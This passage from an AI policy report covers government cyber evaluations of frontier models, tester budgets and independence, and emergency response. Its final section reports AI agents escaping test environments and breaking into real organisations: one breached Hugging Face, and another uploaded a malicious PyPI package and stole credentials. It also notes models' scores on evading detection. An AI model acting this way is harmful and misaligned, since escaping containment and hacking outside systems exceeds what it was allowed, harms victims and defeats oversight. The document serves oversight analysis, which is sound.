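The lag gives officials a rough deadline. If it stayed at 4 to 7 months, an open-weight model as good at hacking as GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November 2026, would appear between March and June 2027. Criminals already use less capable open-weight models. Martin (2026) reported in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September, partly because of "cheap, capable open models". The attackers were still exploiting familiar weaknesses, so organisations could protect themselves by fixing those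 weaknesses before better models arrived.

### Simulated company networks from April to December 2026

AISI also builds whole simulated networks, because a real attack requires a hacker to combine many skills and recover from mistakes. One network, The Last Ones, has about 20 machines, and a full attack on it takes 32 steps. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete them.

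In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete one of AISI's two test networks, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model, according to The Decoder. GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete the network. In May a newer version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts, as Shah (2026) reported in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*. It also completed the other network, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10 attempts. The rise from three successes to six on the first network could be chance, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

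AISI had deliberately left a way into these networks. It then spent five months on a harder one, Zero Energy, which imitates a company doing sensitive commercial research. The American security firm SpecterOps helped to build it, and the NCSC reviewed its design. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger protection and no deliberate way in. AISI tried three OpenAI models on it.

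| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost of using the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed runs | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | | |

GPT-6.2 Astra's twelve successes in a row are unlikely to be luck, since a model with a true success rate below about 78% would have less than a one in twenty chance of matching them (0.78^12 ≈ 0.05). According to AISI, both successful models also did original security research, forming theories about the network and building their own tools to test them, which AISI had not seen in its earlier networks.

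But the conditions favoured the attacker. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists the main ones. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automatic protection, but no person or AI was watching for intruders and responding to them. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than AISI intended. The models had no login details, but they started roughly where an attacker would be after getting a foothold in the company. The network was also small, with no cloud services or real users, and it lacked one standard Windows protection that did not work properly in the simulation.

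The result therefore does not show that someone with the public version of GPT-6.2 Astra could break into a well-defended company. AISI called the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because better tools, more money or human help might improve the models' performance. That is a fair description of what they can do against an undefended network, but active defenders might still stop them.

*Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the private evaluator Irregular, provides some evidence on that point. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on simulated network attacks but only 52% on avoiding detection, the skill that AISI's test left out. That was almost no improvement on GPT-5.6 Sol's 51%.

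### What the government learned

AISI's work was most useful in April, when people disagreed about how dangerous Anthropic's Mythos Preview was. Anthropic considered it so dangerous that it started a programme worth more than $100 million to secure important software, but Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?* describes sceptics who thought the company was exaggerating. Officials had reason to want a second opinion, because a developer can gain from making its product sound powerful.

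AISI could provide one quickly because it had been giving models the same skill tests since 2023, as the law firm Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* points out. It could therefore compare Mythos Preview with earlier models from several companies, and it found a large improvement. According to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, AISI's results for GPT-5.5 a few weeks later suggested that the improvement was not limited to one family of models. Ministers learned from this that the danger would remain even if Anthropic kept its model private.

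The December result contained less new information, because OpenAI had already given the public its first warning. In August the company had announced that it could not rule out its next model reaching "Critical", the highest danger level in its safety policy. A model can reach that level by planning and carrying out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. On 17 November OpenAI applied the rating to GPT-6.2 Astra. AISI agreed with the rating when it published its own results two weeks later.

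AISI's confirmation still had some value, because Irregular had reached the more reassuring conclusion that GPT-6 Astra's abilities "did not extend to successful attacks against fully hardened targets". AISI's network was also hardened, and GPT-6 Astra got through it in every completed run. The extra access, the lack of defenders or a different set of defences could explain the disagreement. A government with only Irregular's report might have worried too little about the model, while one with only AISI's might have missed the model's difficulty in avoiding detection.

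AISI also worked fast. It tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, according to Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026), so officials could have had the result before the public had the model. Twelve runs of 15.4 hours would take nearly eight days one after another, so AISI must have done several at once. OpenAI then launched the model with tighter safeguards, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), but this does not show that AISI's test was the reason. When AISI published, its colleagues at the NCSC warned organisations in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) that the risks had changed for all of them.

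### How long a new test lasts

AISI's older hacking tests defeated every model at first, but two models solved the newest one the first time AISI used it.

| Test | Earlier difficulty | Later result |
|---|---|---|
| Expert-level short tasks | No model completed one before April 2025 | Models saturated AISI's short tasks by May 2026 |
| The Last Ones | No model completed it before April 2026 | Best model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in May |
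| Cooling Tower | No model completed it before May 2026 | Best model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts that month |
| Zero Energy | New in autumn 2026 | Two models succeeded in every completed run on first use |

AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote of Zero Energy, "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer." A simple calculation suggests why it did not. Suppose AISI designs a test with tasks k times as long as today's models can handle. If their time horizon doubles every d months and the test takes b months to build, then

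useful life = d × log₂(k) − b

If the length of task that AI models can complete doubles every 4.7 months and a test takes five months to build, a test four times too hard for today's models will last only 4.4 months after it opens. Models would solve a test twice too hard slightly before it was ready. For a test to last a year, AISI would have to make it about 12 times too hard, and it might then learn nothing for months because every model would fail. This calculation assumes that difficulty depends only on task length and that progress stays steady. The newest models have beaten the 4.7-month trend, so tests may last even less time than this.

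Developers also struggle to keep their tests difficult enough. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100% on ExploitBench, a test of hacking ability, and Irregular's network simulations have also become too easy. Government testers have fallen behind the models, but not obviously behind the companies' own testers. Sceptics are right that developers have better access to each model and more time with it, but these advantages have not kept their tests difficult as models improve.

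Even when models pass a test every time, their cost and speed can still show progress. Both Astra models broke into Zero Energy on every attempt, but the newer one did so at about 60% lower cost and in just over a third of the time. AISI plans a new version that will separate breaking into the network from moving around inside it, which will also remove the confusion caused by the setup error.

A laboratory that tests hacking ability should budget to keep its engineers building new tests. The Institute for Progress expects the American centre's tests to run "for many years before needing major updates", so that the centre can move the engineers who built them to other work. AISI's experience with hacking tests contradicts this. The expectation may be more accurate for chemistry, where the best model still answered only about 67% of the DualChem questions correctly.

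### Staff, pay and turnover

AISI more than tripled its technical staff in about two years. Its early recruits included leaders from Google DeepMind and Oxford, and it opened an office in San Francisco, where several developers are based.

The American centre has far less money for staff. The Institute for Progress allows $350,000 a year for each employee, including benefits, offices and administration. At that rate, the centre's $10 million appropriation would pay for 28 people, with nothing left for computing. The centre also received a $10 million loan from a government technology fund, spread over two years, so the Institute puts the centre's budget for fiscal year 2026 at $15 million, which would still pay for only 42 people.

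The $350,000 is based on a salary of $195,200, the top of the ordinary federal pay scale in Washington. The Institute thinks senior researchers and team leaders would need more, which the government can pay through special categories for scientists. The Federation of American Scientists would add retention bonuses. Developers can also offer shares, so a government will rarely win recruits on pay alone. But it can offer early access to models from several companies and work on problems that require classified knowledge.

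Staff turnover leaves posts empty even if the government can replace everyone who leaves. Suppose each specialist stays for two years and each replacement takes six months, which is the slow end of the American government's faster hiring routes. Each post is then empty for 6 months out of 30, so a laboratory with 100 posts has about 80 people at work. If specialists stay only one year, it has about 67. This calculation ignores the time new staff need to learn the tests.

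The American centre has had trouble keeping even its leaders. The administration dismissed Collin Burns in April 2026, and his replacement resigned within months. Since then, the head of NIST, its parent institute, has also been the centre's acting director, according to ABC News, and other staff have left. In August, members of Congress began asking why the centre had suddenly stopped publishing its test reports. By then, OpenAI had asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support.

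The centre's small budget is only part of the explanation. It had completed more than 40 evaluations by May, so a small team can do useful work if it stays together. More money would let the centre hire people, but they might leave if the government kept replacing their director.

### Estimates of an adequate American budget

The Institute for Progress estimates that the centre would need at least $84 million a year to do all the work assigned to it in President Trump's 2025 AI plan. Developing tests and standards would cost $24.6 million, and running tests and following AI progress around the world would cost another $13.7 million. The centre would spend $10.2 million on sharing its findings and working with industry and other countries, and $3.5 million on bringing experts into government. The remaining $32 million would pay for managers, support staff, overheads, contractors and computing.

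The Institute also describes a $26 million version of the centre that could run basic tests but would have little time for industry or foreign partners. The White House's request for fiscal year 2027, prepared before Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came out, was for about that much, $27 million. Congress does not have to provide all the money, because NIST's leaders have considerable discretion over roughly 70% of a $1.1 billion research account. The $69 million needed to raise the centre's budget from $15 million to $84 million would be about 9% of that discretionary money.

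In a mid-2025 memo, the Federation of American Scientists gave a higher estimate of $155 million to $275 million to set up the laboratory, plus $67 million to $155 million a year. If the government spread the setup cost over the five years of the proposed first authorisation, the total would be $98 million to $210 million a year. The secure facility probably accounts for much of the difference from the Institute's figure. The Federation suggests starting with the Energy Department's existing computers, which would postpone some of the cost.

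The Institute also calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it gave AI testing the same share of government spending as Britain does. This is a poor guide to what the centre needs, because both countries would test the same frontier models at about the same cost. At the exchange rate the Federation used, $1.25 to the pound, AISI's £66 million is about $83 million, almost exactly the Institute's estimate for the centre.

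### A worked budget

The budget below is meant mainly to show which costs matter most. It is for a hypothetical American laboratory with 120 technical staff, slightly more than AISI is known to have.

| Item | Assumption | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Technical staff | 120 people at $350,000 | $42.0 million |
| Support staff | 20 people at $350,000 | $7.0 million |
| Higher pay for senior researchers | 30 people at an extra $200,000 | $6.0 million |
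| Outside specialists | 10% of staff costs | $5.5 million |
| Use of commercial models and rented computers | See below | $9.6 million |
| Building the secure facility | $215 million spread over ten years | $21.5 million |
| Running the secure facility | Guards, electricity, repairs and new chips | $10.0 million |
| **Total** | | **$101.6 million** |

The cost per person, the share for outside specialists and the ratio of six technical staff to each support worker come from the Institute for Progress. The $215 million is the middle of the Federation's range for setting up its laboratory, and probably includes some costs other than the facility. The extra pay, the ten-year period and the running cost of the facility are guesses.

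The computing figure starts from AISI's December test. If the laboratory tests 20 models a year, gives each one 20 sets of tests, and runs each set 12 times at $400 a run, it spends

20 × 20 × 12 × $400 = $1.92 million

Drawing out a model's full ability takes many more runs, so the budget multiplies this by five. The multiplier is another guess, but even doubling it would raise the total by less than a tenth.

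People are by far the largest cost, at more than half of the total. Building one test, Zero Energy, would have cost about $875,000 in staff time at American rates if six people had spent the five months on it, while twelve runs with GPT-6.2 Astra cost about $2,000. A laboratory that has to replace its tests every few months therefore needs additional engineers much more than additional computing power.

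The secure facility is the easiest large item to cut. Without it, the laboratory would cost about $70 million a year and could do its most sensitive work at a nuclear weapons laboratory that already has guards and cleared staff. It would have to pay its share of that site's costs, and it might have to wait for access in an emergency.

### Comparison with public health and with a developer

The hypothetical laboratory would cost about £81 million a year, at $1.25 to the pound. England's Health Protection Agency had £142 million in 2012–13, which would be more in today's money. An AI laboratory can be much smaller, mainly because it does not have to test every patient. It would also cost less than running the supercomputing centre at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which the Federation puts at $200 million to $300 million a year.

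An agency with a large total budget can still have a weak team in one area, as the CDC did when its tiny coronavirus laboratory had to produce a test in 2020. An AI laboratory with $100 million could have the same problem if it assigned most of its staff to hacking and only two people to testing whether AI models help with chemical weapons. Ministers should ask how many people work on each danger, and how many of them the laboratory could lose before the work stopped.

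Developers spend far more than the hypothetical laboratory would. Its annual budget would be about 3% of the FRONTIER Act's spending threshold for developers, which works out at about $3.3 billion a year. Anthropic's programme to secure important software after Mythos Preview was worth about as much as the laboratory's annual budget. But most of a developer's money goes on building and running models, which a testing laboratory does not have to do.

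The laboratory has to compete with developers for staff, but this costs less than it might seem. Giving the other 90 technical staff the same extra $200,000 each as the senior researchers would add $18 million a year, or about 18% of the budget. A rich country could afford this, though its government might find it harder to justify paying a tester more than a cabinet minister.

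## Whether public or private testers are more independent

A laboratory with enough money and good staff is still unreliable if somebody can stop it from reporting what it finds. Developers may want to hide a flaw that would delay a release, and ministers may want to hide a result that embarrasses them or hurts a company they favour. A tester is independent of a developer, or of the government of the day, if that party cannot punish it for an unwelcome result.

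Developers can punish a tester by withdrawing access or payment, or by enforcing a confidentiality agreement. A government can dismiss a tester's director, cut its budget or forbid it to publish. Public testers are usually more exposed to the government and private ones to developers, but this varies widely within each group.

| Tester | Independence from developers | Independence from the government |
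|---|---|---|
| Laboratory inside a ministry | Strong on money, weak on access if developers can refuse it | Weak, because ministers control its budget, leaders and publications |
| Regulator with legal powers | Stronger, because it can penalise a refusal | Partial, because politicians influence it but need a new law to remove its powers |
| Research centre that the government funds and a private body runs | Strong on money, weak on access | Partial, because it relies on the department that sponsors it |
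| Non-profit evaluator with charitable funding | Strong on money, weak on access and sometimes on publication | Strong |
| Company that developers hire | Weak | Strong, unless it needs a government licence |
| Developer's own safety team | None | Fairly strong, though officials can put pressure on the company |

A tester can also lose its independence from both the government and developers at once. In an Associated Press story, critics worried that the White House might mute the American centre's findings in deference to the technology industry. Developers would then influence what the centre reported through the government, even though they paid the centre nothing.

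### What happens when a developer refuses a test

AISI cannot make a developer submit a model for testing, disclose information, change the model or postpone its release. Ministers created AISI without an Act of Parliament, as Rost points out in *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a comparison of six ways of governing AI. If a developer refuses early access, AISI has to wait for the public version, and nobody has to tell Parliament or the public about the refusal. Outsiders may therefore be unable to tell which models AISI has examined.

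Rost rates the British arrangement as "failing" on whether anyone outside the company can correct or stop a dangerous system, but rates it higher on accountability because AISI publishes reports and its testing software. These ratings are one person's judgement, but the lack of legal power is undisputed.

The American system is based on the executive order of 2 June, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's electronic spying agency, decides whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model", considering only its hacking ability. A model that could help someone grow a pathogen but was poor at hacking would not qualify.

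A developer can give the government a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure. If those partners get the model two weeks before the public does, the government could start testing it up to 44 days before public release.

A developer can legally refuse to take part. The Congressional Research Service warns in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that refusals, a narrow definition of covered models, or too short a review could leave gaps in the government's knowledge. A developer might still agree out of fear, since the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two models ten days after the order.

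The administration has kept the details of this framework secret. The non-profit Protect Democracy sued to obtain them (Hale, 2026, *Federal agencies sued amid allegations Trump admin could be using AI framework*). The two sides reached an agreement in September. But in early November the White House's cyber office declined to hand over key documents (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*). Two Democratic senators have asked how much the industry influenced the framework (Gold, 2026, *Democrats press White House on still-secret AI framework*). While the framework stays secret, outsiders cannot tell whether developers helped write the terms of their own testing.

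The European Union has the strongest legal powers. Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market and fine their providers. The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models* (2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The AI Act also lets the Commission appoint outside experts to evaluate models, so it can start testing before it has a large laboratory.

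A fine of 3% of annual turnover is about 11 days' sales (0.03 × 365), so a developer that expected a bad test result to delay a profitable model for months might prefer to pay it. The power to keep the model out of Europe is a bigger threat.

These powers may not apply to a model before its release. The Next Web reported in October that the Commission had asked Anthropic and OpenAI how they contained and tested their models, after AI agents got out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's research exemption covers such testing. Bloomberg reported on 4 December that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month, which could help settle whether the exemption applies. If the lawyers are right, the EU can punish a developer for hiding a released model from inspectors, but it cannot require the pre-release access that AISI often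 gets voluntarily.

| | United Kingdom | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis for testing | Agreements with developers | Executive order and agreements with developers | AI Act |
| Access before release | If the developer agrees | If the developer agrees, for up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Uncertain, because of the research exemption |
| If the developer refuses | AISI waits for the public version | No legal penalty, but possible informal pressure | A fine or restricted sales, if the law covers the model |

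### The American centre in 2026

In April the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead its testing centre, but he lost the job after four days. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that the department decided against him while he was still completing the formalities of joining. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report that the White House had him removed after realising that he had worked for Anthropic. Both accounts could be true, because the first gives no reason for the change.

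The department replaced him with Chris Fall. On 5 May the centre announced its testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST (2026), the agreements allow tests in classified facilities, and experts from across the government may take part. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports that the department removed the details from its website later that month without explanation.

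The June order gave the main role in classified testing to the NSA. NIST, the centre's parent, was only one of the bodies the agencies in charge had to consult. A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told the centre to pause its public reports on AI models while the administration implemented the order, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*.

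The first objection from Congress came from Ted Budd, a senator from the president's own Republican party. On 26 June he wrote to Sean Cairncross, the White House's national cyber director, and Michael Kratsios, its director of science and technology policy. Budd (2026) welcomed the NSA's involvement but asked them to let the centre keep publishing "to the extent possible". He argued that its public reports helped other researchers and had warned businesses about security flaws in Chinese models.

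The centre continued to publish some work. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a 21-page report on a Chinese model, came out on 8 July. CAISI and AISI's joint assessment of Kimi K3 followed later that month. NIST has since listed an item on GLM-5.3, another Chinese model, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people carry out harmful tasks. The pause therefore seems to have mainly affected reports on American models.

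There may be good security reasons not to publish reports on American models, since an enemy could learn from them what the models can do. But a centre that publishes only foreign companies' weaknesses gives customers a misleading comparison. Even the reports on Chinese models became less complete. On 13 August, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna wrote to the Commerce Secretary about reports that the centre no longer published what it found about Chinese propaganda and censorship. Khanna (2026) pointed out that President Trump's own AI plan had called for the centre to publish such findings "as appropriate".

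Fall had resigned on 20 July, three months after taking over. *Trump AI security agency head resigns* (Axios, 2026) reports that, according to a Commerce official, his appointment was always meant to be temporary. Khanna cited reports that the White House had ousted both Fall and Burns, and asked the department to explain, by 1 September, both departures, the missing web pages and the blocked reports. The head of NIST, Arvind Raman, became acting director. The department expected to name a permanent director within weeks but had not done so by early November.

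On 12 October The Information reported a plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) adds that six months earlier the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had invited both men to help run the centre. In November two former officials told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that the centre's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

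These events show that the administration could remove the centre's head, limit what the centre published and change whom its staff answered to within a few months, without asking Congress. They don't prove that anyone changed a test result.

### Whether being close to the White House helps

Some people think working more closely with the White House could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money, according to the same Associated Press story on ABC News. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where officials make decisions about AI.

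A test result is of little use if it reaches the president's advisers after they have decided what to do. The centre has little influence on its own, with a small budget and no permanent director. An official who works with Kratsios every day could explain a result to the advisers before they decide, and could tell the testers which questions the White House needs answered.

Britain's experience shows that a laboratory can be close to the head of government and still publish. AISI has been part of the prime minister's office since July, and in December it reported that two OpenAI models had beaten its hardest test. But those results matched OpenAI's own danger rating and did not embarrass ministers, so publishing them did little to test AISI's freedom.

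The benefits have yet to appear at the American centre. If Kratsios and Cairncross accepted Lutnick's invitation in April, they had a say in running it during the months when it lost two directors and paused reports. Its annual allocation was still $10 million in November. More money would also require help from Congress or from NIST's leaders, who control a large research budget.

The centre could send a few liaison officers to the White House to brief decision-makers, while its director stayed at NIST and decided what the laboratory tested and published. This would provide most of the advantages without giving the White House control. Moving the centre's leaders to the White House makes it harder for testers to know whether a request is a question or an order.

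### Model credits and shared staff

Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab will rely on OpenAI and Anthropic for up to £200 million in computing, technical help and credits for using their AI models. The full amount would equal about three years of AISI's budget.

Credits give a developer more influence over a lab than their cost to the developer suggests. Suppose it costs a developer 40p to provide each £1 of model use. A £100 million gift of credits then costs the developer £40 million, but a lab that lost the gift would have to find up to £100 million in cash or do less work. Researchers might also have to rebuild tools designed for that developer's models.

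The Cabinet Office has a conflict of interest because it announced the gifts and is also responsible for AISI. The credits do not directly pay for tests of OpenAI's or Anthropic's models, since testing AI models is not among the lab's first tasks. But an official might hesitate to publish a harsh AISI report on a company whose credits another programme needs. The government could reduce this risk by publishing the terms of the gifts and making the companies commit to them for several years. It should also keep the lab from judging whether its sponsors' models are safe.

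Public laboratories also have ties to developers through their staff, whom they recruit from developers because few other people have built frontier models. A tester who hopes to return to a developer may avoid offending it. But banning former employees would leave the laboratory short of expertise. The dismissal of Burns suggests that a government can also judge someone's loyalty by their old job.

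Paid waiting periods are a better answer. Suppose a laboratory has 120 technical staff, a third of them leave each year, and half of those want to join developers. Paying these 20 people for six months at an annual salary of $195,200 would cost about $2 million a year, or roughly 2% of the $101.6 million budget worked out earlier for an American laboratory. Testers could also stay out of evaluations of companies they had recently left, though in a small team this might exclude the person who knew the model best.

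### METR's assessment of Anthropic

METR, an American non-profit that tests frontier models, shows both how independent a private evaluator can be and how a developer can limit it. Anthropic gave METR internal data to help it judge whether AI was speeding up the company's research. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought AI's help with the research probably explained most of the increase.

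METR also said that Anthropic's risk report in August had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that only wanted to keep the company's goodwill could have left this out. AISI's best-known findings in 2026, by contrast, supported warnings that Anthropic and OpenAI had already given about their models. METR's criticism is therefore stronger evidence of independence than AISI's findings, though this does not mean AISI would have hidden a disagreement.

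However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said that publishing it could help other developers speed up. That is plausible, since a detailed account of how AI improves research could be useful to a rival. But the redactions prevent readers from checking METR's conclusion, and METR may need Anthropic's permission to do another assessment.

A public laboratory could help with this problem. Its staff could read the full evidence in confidence and say publicly whether it supported METR's conclusions, without repeating the assessment or revealing more to Anthropic's rivals. The FRONTIER Act includes part of this idea. It would give officials an evaluator's full report and the public a redacted one.

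Using two testers who are vulnerable to pressure from different sources makes it harder to suppress a result. Suppose ministers have a one in five chance of silencing a public laboratory about a bad result, and a developer has the same chance of silencing a private evaluator. If the two risks are unrelated, the chance that both testers stay silent is one in 25. But the risks are related when both testers need the same developer's permission to test, because the developer can block both by refusing.

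### Rules that would protect a tester

A founding law would make it harder to quietly close a laboratory or change its purpose. Rost notes that AISI, which had no such law, changed its mandate twice in 15 months and stopped working on bias and discrimination. In America, a bill that the House science committee unanimously approved in June would put the centre into law and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. But Roll Call reports that the bill's sponsor is also working on a wider draft that would both do this and override many state AI laws. A fight over state laws could delay legal protection for the centre.

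A law that only establishes the centre would not have prevented most of what happened in 2026. Officials could still have dismissed Burns and paused the reports. The law would also have to specify who can remove the director and who decides what to publish.

Fixed terms would help protect directors from dismissal. If a director had a five-year term that the government could end only for misconduct, it could not dismiss them over a previous job at Anthropic. The protection would have to begin when the government announced the appointment, because Burns had apparently not finished joining. The rules would also need to set a deadline for filling the post, or a government could leave an acting director in charge for years. In the United States, courts might not uphold such limits, since recent Supreme Court decisions have weakened the independence of federal agencies. A laboratory that only tests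 and advises might be easier to protect than one that can ban products.

The Office for Budget Responsibility, which publishes Britain's official economic forecasts, is a useful precedent. It has had a legal basis since 2011. The Treasury pays for it, but the chancellor needs the consent of a parliamentary committee to appoint or dismiss its head. AISI could have similar protection without leaving government.

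A duty to publish would have made the largest difference to the American centre. It would have to be more precise than "as appropriate" or "to the extent possible", because officials can always decide that publication is inappropriate. The law could, for example, require a summary of every completed evaluation within 60 days of a model's release, whether the model was American or Chinese. Testers could send dangerous details to a congressional committee with security clearance and give the developer time to fix weaknesses first. The law should also require AISI to name each developer that denies it early access, so that a refusal would do some damage to the company's reputation even without a fine.

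Developers might share less if they expected the results to become public. According to NIST, American developers often provide models to the centre with safeguards reduced or removed, and they might stop if reports described exactly how such a model misbehaved. Publishing conclusions but not methods would lower this risk, though a company that objects to the conclusions might still refuse to share its models.

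A levy would protect the laboratory's income from sudden political cuts. If six developers shared the $101.6 million budget equally, each would pay about $17 million a year. That is about 0.5% of the $3.3 billion in annual AI spending at which the FRONTIER Act would start to apply. Britain already funds its financial regulator with fees from the companies that the regulator supervises. The law would have to set the levy, because developers could punish the laboratory by stopping a voluntary payment. Even then, the laboratory would have a reason to want the industry to prosper, and politicians could still limit how much of the levy it might spend. A levy would also have done little to prevent the events of 2026, when officials controlled the centre without cutting its allocation.

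The United States could also separate the people who judge models from those who set the standard. Under the June order, the NSA does much of both. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) suggests that federally funded research centres, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, check the standards and assess models. These centres already have secure buildings and cleared staff, and limits on their outside work prevent developers from funding them. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Each review would take longer. The Defense Department would choose and sponsor the centres, so they would be more independent of developers than of the government.

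Under the same proposal, NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. Early use of a frontier model could be valuable to a bank or an electricity company, so secret criteria would make it easy for an administration to reward its friends.

Public and private testers both depend mainly on developers for access, and a legal right of access would reduce that dependence. The right would have to apply before release and cover versions with the safeguards off to be useful. It should also let the laboratory bring in an outside evaluator and protect that evaluator from retaliation by the developer. The EU's uncertainty over research shows that the law must mention unreleased models explicitly. The penalty should include delaying the release, since a fine worth 11 days' sales may be too small.

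Such a right would not protect anyone from the government. Ministers could tell their laboratory not to use it against a favoured company, or to use it only against one they disliked. The law could prevent this by requiring the same test for every model above a published threshold and letting developers appeal to a court if officials treated them differently.

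## What a government must be able to do in an AI emergency

A legal right of access would help testers study a model before its release. In an emergency, officials may have only hours to respond, and at first they may not know whether an AI model is involved.

An AI emergency is an event in which an AI system causes or is about to cause serious harm that its developer and the owners of the affected systems cannot stop in time by themselves. Egan and colleagues want the US government to agree on a working definition of an AI incident before it needs one. Their definition would separate attacks on AI systems, attacks that use AI, and AI failures that spread to critical infrastructure or threaten national security. Officials can then tell whom to call first. If a criminal is using a commercial model to attack a hospital, the developer can close the account, but if the hospital's own AI system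 has failed, the hospital has to switch it off.

The response has six steps, and different organisations hold the abilities it requires.

| Step | Who can do it now | What a government can buy on the day | What must exist beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect the problem | Victims, developers, cloud providers, cyber agencies | Very little | Monitoring and a duty to report |
| Find out whether a model caused it | The developer, if the model runs on its servers; cyber agencies for the victim's systems | Extra investigators | Records of what the model and the attacker did |
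| Reproduce the behaviour | Developers, testing institutes, outside evaluators | Extra testers, under an existing contract | Staff, test systems and access to the model |
| Decide on a measure | Ministers and senior officials | Outside advice | Legal powers, and thresholds for using them |
| Carry it out | Developers, cloud providers, owners of affected systems | Repair crews | Contacts and practised procedures |
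| Declare it over | Whoever imposed the measure | Independent checks of the repair | Criteria for ending it |

A government can spend money to add staff during a crisis, just as spending increased COVID-19 testing in England in 2020. But it cannot recover records that nobody kept, and it can hardly write a law or agree on a threshold in a few hours.

### Who detected the break-ins of 2026

In July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, found an intruder in its systems. In its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, the company attributed the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent. The agent reached some internal data and several of the company's credentials (the passwords and keys its services use). Hugging Face detected and analysed the attack largely with its own AI. It reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible,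 according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

The agents belonged to OpenAI and had escaped from an isolated test environment through a previously unknown software flaw. The hacking lasted from 9 to 13 July and involved more than 17,600 actions, according to the Washington Examiner's *Hugging Face says OpenAI agent was in system days before attack* (2026).

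OpenAI took a week after the hacking ended to realise that its own models were responsible. According to Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 16 July to ask whether the attack had affected it. On 19 July OpenAI discovered an attack on one of its internal systems. The next day it asked Hugging Face to cancel some stolen credentials, learned that Hugging Face had already done so, and recognised that both companies were investigating the same incident.

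OpenAI's announcement the next day led Anthropic to start, on 23 July, a review of 141,006 of its own test runs (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Within a day, Anthropic had stopped its hacking tests and found six runs in which Claude models broke into three real organisations, the earliest in April. It managed to reach two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

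In one of these runs, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public software repository. Fifteen real systems downloaded and ran it before PyPI's automatic security removed it about an hour later. One of them belonged to a security company, and the model stole the company's credentials and used them to get further into its systems.

The search also missed a fourth incident, a break-in from January. Anthropic found it in August while assembling records for METR to review, in a set that its first scan had overlooked. Preparing for an outside review therefore improved Anthropic's own search before METR had read anything.

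Other developers had similar accidents. In early August, Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked an outside system because of a testing company's mistake, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (Rep. Lieu's office, 2026).

According to the published accounts, a victim or a developer discovered each of these break-ins, and governments learned of them from the companies. Officials could verify little for themselves. Fortune (2026) reported that by 24 July, OpenAI and Hugging Face still had not published the exact date of the attack.

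Occasional inspections would probably have missed the six break-ins in Anthropic's 141,006 runs. An inspector who read 1,000 runs at random would have had about a 4% chance of seeing any of them (1 − (1 − 6/141,006)^1,000 ≈ 0.04). To check a developer's review of its runs, a government needs all the records, software that can search them, and staff who understand what the software finds. It could hire METR or another evaluator to do this, but only if the developer has kept the records and agrees to share them.

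### Establishing whether AI is to blame

Hugging Face could tell that AI agents had attacked it, but not whose they were. Its records showed what the agents did inside its own systems, but OpenAI had the evidence linking the agents to a hacking test.

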